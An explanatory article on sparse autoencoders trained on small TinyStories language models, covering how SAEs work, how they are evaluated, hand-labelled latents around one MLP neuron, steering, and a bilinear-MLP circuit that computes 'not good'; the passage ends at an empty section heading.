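# Sparse autoencoders trained on small TinyStories language models and what their features show

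## Sparse autoencoders and the story models they were trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret one number at a time. An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few learned directions chosen from thousands, and people can label many of these directions. For example, one is used when the text contains a girl's name, and another at the opening of a story. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to models as large as OpenAI's GPT-4. Some of this work has focused on very small models that write only simple children's stories.

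### The stories

The stories come from *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023), a study of how small a language model can be and still write coherent English. At the time, models with around 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), such as GPT-2 small, could rarely keep a text consistent beyond a few words. Eldan and Li suspected that the training text was the reason. A model trained on Wikipedia has to store a huge number of facts as well as grammar, and a small model may not have room for both. Writing children's stories requires grammar, cause and effect, and keeping track of characters, but few facts and a small vocabulary. Quanta Magazine reported in 2023 that Eldan hoped such stories would make small models easier to train and understand.

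OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the stories. A large model given the same prompt repeatedly produces much the same story, even at high sampling temperatures, so the prompts had to vary. Eldan and Li listed about 1,500 basic words that a child of three or four would know, and put a random verb, noun and adjective from the list into each prompt. They also added randomly chosen story elements, such as a dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral. One prompt required the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", at least one dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 generated a story about Lily, who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings the roof down on the decorations.

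The full collection holds about two million stories, by the count in *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025). A companion set, TinyStories-Instruct, puts some of the requirements in front of each story: the words, the elements, a short summary, or a sentence that must appear. Researchers therefore know what went into a story, which they do not know for ordinary web text. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) published a successor in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, with two million stories each in English and Japanese and finer control over the prompts. They reported that models learn more efficiently from these stories than from TinyStories and are easier to interpret.

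### The models

The story models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and learns to predict the next one. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it twice. First, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "she" can include information about a character named Lily. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Its neurons compute weighted sums of the vector's entries, and a second set of weights turns the neurons' values back into a vector of the original width.

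Both steps add their output to the running vector rather than overwriting it. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Three story models recur in the SAE work. Two come from Eldan and Li. TinyStories-1M has a million parameters, 8 layers and a width of 64, and the other model has 33 million parameters in 2 layers. Both use only the 10,000 most common tokens, and each trains in at most 30 hours on a single GPU.

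The models differ considerably in ability. In one test prompt, Alice asks her mother whether cows can fly. The mother says no in the 33-million-parameter model's continuation and yes in that of TinyStories-1M, which failed every factual prompt in the test. The larger model still lost track of objects. Given a prompt in which Alice takes an apple out of a bag that also holds a carrot, then reaches in again, it wrote that she took "the carrot and the carrot and the carrot". Such limits also restrict what the SAE can find, since it can't be expected to find a concept that TinyStories-1M never learned.

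The third is *tinymodel*, a 4-layer model with 44 million parameters and a width of 768, which the independent researcher Noa Nabeshima built for interpretability work. It comes with SAEs and with transcoders (sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input). Each of its MLPs has 3,072 neurons with a ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The model has no layer normalisation, the rescaling that most transformers apply to a vector before each attention step and each MLP. This simplifies analysis, because rescaling makes the effect of any one direction depend on the rest of the vector. Without it, whatever a layer adds to the residual stream reaches the next layer at its original size.

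### Neurons and superposition

Eldan and Li first tried to interpret such a model through its neurons, the obvious units to examine. They ran 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, through their one-million-parameter model and marked the tokens on which a given neuron took its highest values. They chose the first two neurons in the next-to-last layer to avoid selecting only interpretable ones. One fired on pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, the other on verbs for what a character did. The neuron with the largest values fired where a story introduces its protagonist, as in "a girl named Amy". For two neurons from the much larger GPT-2 XL, the tokens marked for each showed no common theme.

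This evidence was encouraging but limited, because it covers only a handful of neurons and the method looks only at each neuron's highest activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, warned that many neurons look monosemantic (responding to one thing) at their highest activations but turn out to be polysemantic (responding to several unrelated things) at lower ones. In the study's one-layer model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

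One explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the text that the model is thought to represent, such as "this is a girl's name". A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions if it tolerates some interference, meaning that when one feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with it also appears weakly present. The tradeoff is worthwhile when features are rare, because two rare features seldom occur together and a ReLU can cut off the weak false signals.

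Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in tiny networks that had to compress five invented features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, a network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones along overlapping directions.

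Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained networks under such strict limits on how many neurons could be active that superposition was impossible, and many of the neurons were still polysemantic. Training favours such neurons because they can predict better than neurons that respond to a single situation. Suppose a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with its own correct token. If it fires only in the first situation, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. The team concluded that designing a language model without polysemantic neurons would not work, and that researchers would have to decompose an ordinary model after training it.

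### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs are the tool they chose for this. The version that Bricken and colleagues used, and that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used with small changes in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, has become the baseline for everything later. It starts from an activation $x$, for example the 768 numbers in the residual stream at one token. An encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number for each latent. A latent is one unit of the SAE, and the number of latents is the dictionary size, usually several times the width of the activation. A ReLU then sets the negative numbers to zero:

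$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

Each latent $i$ also has a decoder direction $d_i$, a vector of the same length as $x$. The decoder multiplies every latent's value by its direction and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small over a very large number of activations:

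$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as L1, which adds up the values of all the latents. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The training uses no labels for names, morals or story openings. People or another language model label the latents afterwards by looking at the text on which they fire.

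A two-dimensional example shows what the L1 penalty does. Suppose an autoencoder has no decoder bias and three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The first two latents can reconstruct the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly with the values 1.2 and 1.6. The third can do it alone with the value 2.0, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Both reconstructions have zero error, but the L1 sum is 2.8 with two latents and 2.0 with one, so the loss is lower with one.

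This comparison is valid only if the directions keep the same length. If the third direction could grow to (1.2, 1.6), a value of 1.0 would give the same reconstruction at half the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues rescale the directions to a fixed length to prevent this.

The encoder also has to find the answer with the lower sparsity penalty in one pass. If it only measured how far the activation points along each of the three directions, it would get 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, all three latents would fire, and the reconstruction would be twice as large as it should be. A bias of −1.6 on the first two latents would keep them from firing here, but also on activations where either one should fire at a lower value. Training has to find weights and biases that work tolerably across all the text.

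The L1 penalty has the side effect of pushing every latent's value down, because it increases with the size of the value. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the best value for the third latent in the example is 1.8 rather than 2.0, because the error rises from 0 to 0.04 but the penalty falls from 0.80 to 0.72. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this shrinkage with TopK, an older activation function that keeps the $k$ largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK makes the penalty unnecessary, so the loss is the squared error, usually with a small extra term that revives latents that have stopped firing. With $k$ = 1 in the example, the third latent alone leaves no error, while either of the others alone leaves an error of at least 1.44.

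TopK uses the same number of latents, $k$, for every token, including tokens with little to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so one token can have many active latents and another very few. On GPT-2 small, the number per token ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that a token's active latents don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK on both models tested, but the team did not check whether people found the latents easier to interpret. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE in its experiments.

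### Measuring the result

L0 and the fraction of variance unexplained are two of the four numbers that describe most SAEs. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. When it is low, a reader has only a few labels to consider at a time. The fraction of variance unexplained is the total squared error of the reconstructions divided by the total squared error of always guessing the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect SAE and 1 for one that does no better than guessing the average. Some papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 minus this fraction, as *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) does with the public test suite SAEBench.

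A higher L0 allows a closer reconstruction and so a lower fraction unexplained, which means that neither number is very informative without the other. Even together they can be misleading. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could explain nothing and still reach an L0 of 1 with no error, by giving every possible activation its own latent.

Squared error also counts all variation in an activation equally, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers therefore replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction while the language model runs, and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises. Bricken and colleagues compared this rise with the rise caused by setting the whole MLP to zero. Their main SAE, with 4,096 latents, raised the loss 21% as much as zeroing the MLP did, so it recovered 79% of the loss. An SAE with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

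Scores of this sort overstate the quality of an SAE on the residual stream, because they compare its reconstructions with removing the residual stream entirely, which leaves a transformer able to predict almost nothing. The largest SAE from Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

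The fourth number, the automated interpretability score, measures how well a description of a latent predicts where it fires. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes the description. A language model then uses only that description to predict where the latent will fire in new text. Cunningham and colleagues scored the correlation between predicted and actual values. In one layer, a latent described as "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, and one for words that begin with W scored 0.55. Another, supposedly for actions, scored −0.11, so its description did not help predict when it fired. Newer work often uses a different scale. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the SAEBench score as the share of text sequences for which the language model correctly predicts whether the latent fires. The two scales can't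 be compared directly, because 0.5 is a respectable correlation but only chance accuracy on a balanced set of sequences.

A description can also score well when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well, although the unit did not fire on most uses of the word. This mistake is easy to make in a story model, where a few stock phrases make up much of the text.

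### Why story models, and what they lack

The Anthropic team chose a one-layer model because a small model probably has fewer features, so a small dictionary may cover them, and small dictionaries take so little compute that dozens can be trained. However, their model was trained on a large mixed collection of text, and many of its latents concerned DNA sequences, base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) and similar material. A story model takes just as little compute, and its training text covers a much narrower range of subjects. Anyone can judge whether a latent fires on girls' names, for example. The text is still English with subjects, objects, negation and plots, all of which the invented data of the toy networks lacked. According to *Self-Ablating Transformers*, models trained on TinyStories probably develop only simple circuits, such as the one that works out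 who receives a gift in a sentence with two names.

The central difficulty is that nobody has a list of the features a story model uses. Elhage and colleagues could check their toy networks because they had invented the features. Cunningham and colleagues refer to "unknown, ground truth network features". Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model is made of features or features are only a convenient description.

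A latent that merges two of the model's features can score well on all four measures. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the model stores "girl" along (1, 0) and "start of the story" along (0, 1), and the two often occur together. The L1 penalty is still lower with the single latent at (0.6, 0.8). L0 is lower too, the error stays at zero, and a label like "girl who appears at the start of a story" may well earn a high interpretability score.

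The narrowness of the text also raises a doubt, because so many of the stories open with the same words that an SAE might devote a latent to them whether or not the model uses this pattern. Bricken and colleagues tested for this problem in their own model by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys what the model has learned, and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting latents fired on single tokens, and the rest were hard to interpret, so the richer latents from the intact model did reflect what it had learned.

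Interventions gave them stronger evidence. When they removed a latent for Arabic script from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also found a similar latent in a second model that differed only in its random starting point. These tests can show that a direction affects the model's output, but not whether it is one feature, part of one, or several merged together. The records of what each TinyStories prompt required are only a partial ground truth, because they describe the stories and don't label the vectors inside the model.

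## Labelling features in a 33-million-parameter story model

*How polysemantic can one neuron be?* (Anders, January 2024) describes an attempt to label by hand the latents of an SAE trained on a story model. Evan Anders used Eldan and Li's two-layer, 33-million-parameter model and an SAE that Lovis Heindrich and Lucia Quirke had trained on it. The SAE has 32,768 latents, about 30 of which are active on an average token. It reconstructs the neuron values of the MLP in the model's second and final layer, so each decoder direction has one entry per neuron. Anders wanted to know how many features a single neuron can take part in and what those features have in common.

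To see how much the SAE misses, Anders compared the model's prediction loss under three conditions on a few randomly chosen stories. With the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real neuron values, the loss was about 25% above normal. With the MLP deleted (its values set to zero), it was 115% above normal. If the normal loss is $L$, the other two values are $1.25L$ and $2.15L$, and the share of the gap that the SAE recovers is

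$$\frac{2.15L - 1.25L}{2.15L - L} = \frac{0.90}{1.15} \approx 0.78$$

This 78% is close to the 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for their main SAE, though they used a different model. A few stories give only a rough estimate, and a loss 25% above normal is a substantial error. The labels can describe only the part of the MLP's work that the SAE captures.

### How often the latents fire

Anders ran about 700,000 tokens through the model and counted how often each latent was active. A few fired on almost every token, and many fired about once in 1,000 or 10,000 tokens. This fits the size of the dictionary. With 30 of 32,768 latents active on each token, the average latent fires on about one token in 1,100.

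Anders then ranked the latents from most to least common. Over roughly the first thousand, frequency followed a power law, falling by the same factor each time the rank doubled. An exponential decline fitted the rarer latents slightly better, though Anders judged this by eye. The curve could help researchers decide how common to make each invented feature in toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues. But it describes the latents of only one SAE, and Anders asked whether SAEs recover the distribution of features in English or distort it.

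Training can distort the distribution of how often latents fire, at the rare end. In February 2024, Anthropic researchers wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research series, that most latents in their very wide SAEs fell into an "ultralow density cluster". These latents fired very rarely and had no obvious meaning. Anders does not mention such a cluster in the story model.

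The most frequently firing latents are few, but they may account for much of the reconstruction. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each latent's share of the total activation on a token, which they call its dominance, in hundreds of SAEs trained on larger models, with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents. The ten most frequently firing latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The most dominant latents were also harder to interpret than the rest and more often had near-duplicates. Anders chose which latents to label by other criteria, so those labels give little evidence of what the always-active latents do in a story model.

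### Neuron 703

Anders measured how closely a latent is aligned with neuron $j$ by squaring that neuron's entry in the decoder direction $d$ and dividing by the sum of all the squares:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{d_j^2}{\sum_k d_k^2}$$

A latent that copies one neuron has a share of 1 for that neuron and 0 for every other neuron. A latent with entries of 0.6 and 0.8 on two neurons has shares of 0.36 and 0.64.

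Most of the latents Anders examined were spread across many neurons, with less than half of the total in their ten largest entries. Some were concentrated in one or a few neurons, and these all fired more than once per 1,000 tokens. Anders then assigned every latent to the neuron with the largest share and counted how many each neuron received. Many neurons received only a few, but neuron 703 received 475, about 1.4% of the dictionary, split fairly evenly between rare and common latents.

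That count only loosely answers the question in Anders's title, because a neuron can have the largest share of a direction and still contribute very little to it. Suppose a direction has entries of 0.03 on a thousand neurons and 0.1 on neuron 703. Neuron 703 then has the largest share, but that share is only 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. A neuron that is active on most tokens could have the largest share in hundreds of directions because most reconstructions need a little of it. So the 475 latents show that neuron 703 takes part in a very large number of features, but not that it represents 475 of them.

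### What the latents respond to

To see when each latent aligned with neuron 703 fires, Anders searched about 1.8 million tokens for the ten on which it was most active, and printed them with the surrounding text. To see how the latent affects the prediction, Anders listed beside these examples the ten next tokens whose scores it raises most. Computing this list requires only the model's weights and the latent's decoder direction. The MLP's output weights turn the decoder direction into a vector in the residual stream, and the model's final matrix turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The method works well here because no later layer can change what the last MLP adds.

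Anders labelled about 100 latents with the largest activations and 50 that pointed most strongly at neuron 703. Some fired in the opening "Once upon a time", and many fired in sentences that begin "The moral of the story". A large group responded to happiness or excitement and made an exclamation mark more likely. Others promoted verbs that would suit the sentence, including three that fired for verbs ending in -ing. Anders particularly liked a group that fired on different kinds of objects, each in a fixed context.

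These are recognisable parts of a children's story, and several match elements that Eldan and Li put in the prompts, such as the moral. However, the sample covers less than half a percent of the dictionary. Anders selected the latents for their connection to one neuron and did not count how many fell into each group. Many also seemed "hyper-specific" to Anders, who wondered what researchers gain from knowing them.

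Latents with large activations were fairly easy to label, and neuron 703 made up little of their directions. The other half of the sample, latents that pointed strongly at neuron 703, were harder to interpret. Anders left the reason open, but a plausible explanation is that the neuron responds to many unrelated things, so a latent that mostly copies it responds to the same mixture. The difference between the halves was one person's impression, which Anders called "very qualitative", and a proper test would have someone rate the latents without knowing which half they came from.

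### What ten top examples can show

A latent that fires once in 1,000 tokens fires about 1,800 times in 1.8 million tokens, so its ten strongest examples are only about 0.6% of the total. The weaker examples can be quite different, as Bricken and colleagues had warned about neurons. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. If Socrates always produces higher values, Los Angeles will never appear in the top ten.

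A random sample of text doesn't easily solve this problem. Zhang and Wang's imaginary latent fires on 0.01% of tokens, so a random sample of 1,000 tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case. Anyone checking rare latents has to look for the weaker cases deliberately.

Narrow text makes the problem worse. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, that seemed to encode one simple concept but encoded something far more complex. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion, and every SAE latent is computed from a weighted combination of neurons. The study traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the text, since common collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. TinyStories covers a much narrower slice. Suppose a latent responds to any general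 statement about how people should behave. In these stories, nearly all such statements follow "The moral of the story is", so the latent's top examples would suggest that it responds to that phrase. A label based on those examples would predict the latent's behaviour on TinyStories quite well but would be wrong about what it represents.

Because of a programming mistake, Anders's code for a while passed activations from the first layer's MLP into the SAE, which had been trained on the second layer's. The top examples sometimes still looked interpretable. All ten might be line breaks in a similar context, for instance. Anders wondered whether the model stores features along the same directions in both layers.

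For MLP neurons this is unlikely, because their numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in the first layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, would not change what the model computes. Neuron 703 in the first layer therefore has no particular connection to neuron 703 in the second, and a direction learned in one layer is more or less a random direction in the other.

The simpler explanation is that the top examples for a random direction can also look consistent. In an early layer, a token's activations depend heavily on the token itself, so all line breaks have similar activations. If line breaks happen to lie furthest along some direction, they will make up all ten top examples, and the surrounding text will also look similar because the stories are so repetitive.

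Later work on larger models supports this explanation. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the result. They computed automated interpretability scores for 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In a control, they gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that even two line breaks had unrelated vectors. Scores in the largest model then fell almost to chance. This suggests that much of the apparent meaning in the randomised models came from token identity.

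*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs whose encoder or decoder kept random values throughout training had latents nearly as interpretable as those of fully trained SAEs.

These results cast more doubt on some of Anders's labels than on others. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomised models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, while those from trained models fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. A latent for a stock phrase such as "Once upon a time" is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. A latent that fires on many different objects in the same context is better evidence, because a random direction is less likely to group different tokens by their role.

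The story model's small size is another reason to trust the labels. In the smallest models that Heap and colleagues tested, the randomised versions scored clearly worse than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had found a similar difference in their one-layer model.

The promoted tokens provide a further check because they come from the weights and don't depend on which examples someone reads. If a latent's top examples are all excited sentences and it also promotes the exclamation mark, two separate kinds of evidence agree. If the activations came from the wrong layer, there would be no reason to expect the two to agree.

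### Steering stories with a latent

A more direct test is to activate a latent artificially and read the story that the model then writes. Researchers call this steering. In its usual form, they add a fixed vector to the activations at each token while the model generates text:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ can be a latent's decoder direction, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to apply it. If a label such as "excitement" is right, the story should become more excited as $\alpha$ increases. If $\alpha$ is too high, the activations move far outside their normal range and the text becomes incoherent. Comparing two steering methods fairly therefore requires measuring both how often the intended concept appears and how coherent the story remains.

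*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Controlling Open-Ended Text Generation* applies this test to TinyStories models, the smallest setting where it says the question makes sense. The team built an automatic pipeline that finds concepts in the stories and extracts a steering vector for each without human labels. They measured how well these vectors controlled the text, then looked for SAE latents with similar effects. In a significant number of cases, a single latent offered a better tradeoff between concept strength and coherence than the steering vectors.

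This is stronger evidence than top examples, because it shows that the direction affects what the model writes. It doesn't show that a typical latent steers well, since the team searched the dictionary for latents that did. Results on larger models have been less favourable. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Both findings can hold, because a dictionary may contain some excellent steering directions and still do worse on average across a fixed list of concepts.

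Steering would reveal little more about the latents that Anders labelled, because they belong to the last layer. Apart from the effect of a final rescaling, adding a latent's direction raises the scores of the same next tokens at every position, and Anders had already listed those tokens. Steering with an exclamation-mark latent would produce more exclamation marks whether or not anything exciting had happened. To test whether a latent represents excitement itself, researchers would have to steer at an earlier layer, where later layers can still process the change.

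### Neurons as an alternative

Anders took the usual view that individual neurons are too polysemantic to be useful units, which is the main reason for training an SAE on them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged part of that view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a particular behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model about 240 times as large as Anders's story model.

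Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should score "have" higher than "has". The team estimated how much each unit contributed to the difference between the two scores and kept the units that contributed most. They set the rest to their average values and measured how much of the difference remained. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, and circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of SAE latents.

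Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, where the second set of weights has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons' own values were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the model more likely to use individual neurons as units. The rest of the improvement came from a better method of estimating each unit's contribution. Neurons also leave nothing out, whereas the SAE that Anders used failed to recover about 22% of the loss gap.

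Single neurons could also have clear effects. The team asked Llama 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of them, rescaling one neuron's value changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron's description, generated automatically from text that activated it, mentioned the word "is" in text about state capitals, which only hinted at this effect.

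This evidence doesn't show that a neuron like 703 is monosemantic, because the agreement test uses one kind of sentence at a time, and a neuron that is essential there can have an unrelated role in other text. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE method compare it with plain neurons, which would take little compute on a story model. The result might differ from Llama's, because the team suspects that neurons have become sparser with newer designs such as the gated MLP, in which one set of values scales another.

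## How a story model computes "not good" from simpler features

A label such as "excitement" describes when a latent fires, and its promoted tokens show how it changes the prediction, but neither explains how the model computes the latent from what was already in the residual stream. This is hard to work out from the weights of an ordinary MLP. Whether each ReLU neuron is on depends on the whole input vector, so researchers usually have to run text through the model to find out. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoided this problem by training a story model with a different kind of MLP. They found a small circuit in the model that combines a word such as "not" with signs that a story is going badly, and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next.

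### An MLP made of products

The team used a bilinear MLP, which is a gated MLP without the activation function. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input vector $x$ and multiplies them:

$$h_a = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x)$$

The product of the two sums is not linear in $x$, because doubling $x$ doubles each sum and makes their product four times as large. The MLP then multiplies each neuron's output vector $p_a$ by $h_a$ and adds up the results, as an ordinary MLP does.

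Now suppose an SAE reconstructs this MLP's output, and one of its latents has the encoder direction $e$. Biases aside, the encoder gives that latent the value

$$e \cdot \sum_a h_a p_a = \sum_a (e \cdot p_a)(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top Q x, \qquad Q = \sum_a (e \cdot p_a)\, w_a v_a^\top$$

The expression $x^\top Q x$ is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of two entries of $x$. The entry $Q_{ij}$ is the weight on $x_i x_j$. Since $x_i x_j$ equals $x_j x_i$, replacing $Q_{ij}$ and $Q_{ji}$ with their average changes nothing and makes $Q$ symmetric. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $r_i$ at right angles to one another. With eigenvectors of length 1, the quadratic form becomes a sum of squares:

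$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (r_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector contributes separately to the latent's value. A positive eigenvalue raises it when the input points along the eigenvector, in either direction, and a negative eigenvalue lowers it. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few input directions determine most of the latent's value.

A second SAE, trained on the MLP's input, connects these directions to features that people can label. For two input latents with decoder directions $d_j$ and $d_k$, the number $d_j^\top Q\, d_k$ measures how strongly the pair raises or lowers the output latent when both are active, and calculating it requires no text.

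The eigenvectors are not always easy to label. In a preliminary study, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) trained a one-layer bilinear story model. The MLP in such a model directly affects the next-token scores, so they could use a word's output direction in place of an SAE latent. They took the direction for "swim" and subtracted the average direction of other verbs, such as "run" and "climb". One positive eigenvector responded to stories about aquatic animals, and a negative one to water in which nobody swims, such as rain and puddles. But eigenvectors can be polysemantic, just as neurons can. The strongest positive one responded both to phrases like "love to", which a verb can follow, and to putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit".

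### When both features have to be present

The simplest useful case has two features along perpendicular directions. Let $a$ be the strength of negation in the input and $b$ the strength of negative sentiment. Suppose neither affects the output latent alone, so $Q$ has zeros on its diagonal and a single number $q$ off it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & q \\ q & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = 2qab$$

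The result is zero unless both features are present, so the MLP computes something like a logical AND. The eigenvalues of this matrix are $+q$ and $-q$. Their eigenvectors point along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which splits the result into two squares:

$$2qab = \frac{q(a+b)^2}{2} - \frac{q(a-b)^2}{2}$$

When only negation is present, $b$ is zero, so the two squares are equal and cancel. When both features are present at the same strength, the second square is zero and only the first remains.

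An AND would therefore produce two eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign, but so would a latent that one feature raises and an unrelated feature lowers. In the latter case each feature would lie along one of the eigenvectors, whereas in an AND both features lie halfway between them. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires knowing the directions of the input features.

### The sentiment negation circuit

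The story model has 6 layers, about 33 million parameters and a width of 512. Pearce and colleagues trained it on a cleaned version of TinyStories, because about 20% of the original stories were exact duplicates. Their TopK SAEs kept 30 latents active per token and had a dictionary of 2,048 latents, a sixteenth the size of the one Anders studied.

In layer 4, the team found two output latents that fire on negation words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely, so the team named it "not-good" after the resulting phrase. The other, "not-bad", makes "bad", "hurt" and "sad" more likely. For example, the not-good latent fires when Lily's mother tells her to stay away from a ladder because it is not safe, and the not-bad latent fires when a mother explains that a friendly bee will not hurt her child.

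The surrounding story helps predict which kind of word will follow "not". If a character is in danger, "not safe" is a likely phrase, and if everything is going well, "not hurt" is more likely. The strongest interactions for the not-good latent fit this pattern. Input latents for negation interact strongly and positively with input latents that promote negative words (the team's labels for these include "dangerous actions" and "nervous / worried"). Neither group has much effect alone. The one positive-sentiment latent among the top interactions interacts negatively with negation, so the two together lower the not-good latent.

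The matrix $Q$ for this latent has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. In the two-feature case, these eigenvalues give the following values for the output latent:

| Input | Negation $a$ | Negative sentiment $b$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation alone | 1 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Negative sentiment alone | 0 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Negation with positive sentiment | 1 | −1 | −1.32 |

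The last row simplifies the real model by treating positive sentiment as the opposite of negative sentiment. It also suggests where the not-bad latent comes from. The decoder directions of the two latents are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. If their encoder directions are also nearly opposite, the same calculation with its sign reversed makes the not-bad latent fire when negation occurs in a happy context.

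The two latents may therefore represent a single quantity that can be positive or negative. An ordinary SAE can't represent such a quantity with one latent, because its latents never take negative values. In experiments on synthetic data in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a standard SAE needed two decoder directions for each pair of opposite features, while an SAE that allowed negative values needed one. The MLP's design may also encourage such pairs. Logan Riggs notes in *If you're interpreting less than 1b parameter models* (2026) that the product in a gated neuron can be positive or negative, so one output vector can serve two features that never occur together.

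The input features also point in the directions an AND requires. A sentiment latent alone affects both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, but adding negation strongly activates the positive eigenvector. As a check that did not depend on the SAEs, the team projected two other vectors onto the same eigenvectors: the difference between the model's output directions for "bad" and "good", and the MLP's input when the text was only "not". These lined up with the clusters of sentiment and negation latents, so the pattern is less likely to be a product of SAE training.

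The two eigenvectors only roughly reproduce the not-good latent's behaviour. The value computed from them has a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's actual activation, rising to 0.76 at large values, so it accounts for about 44% and 58% of the variation respectively. A simple AND of negation and sentiment therefore describes the latent's strongest activations well, but it omits much of what determines the exact value.

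The team also says that it cherry-picked this circuit. The example shows that a story model can contain an interpretable AND, but it can't show how many other latents have such a simple explanation.

### Do a few eigenvectors explain most latents?

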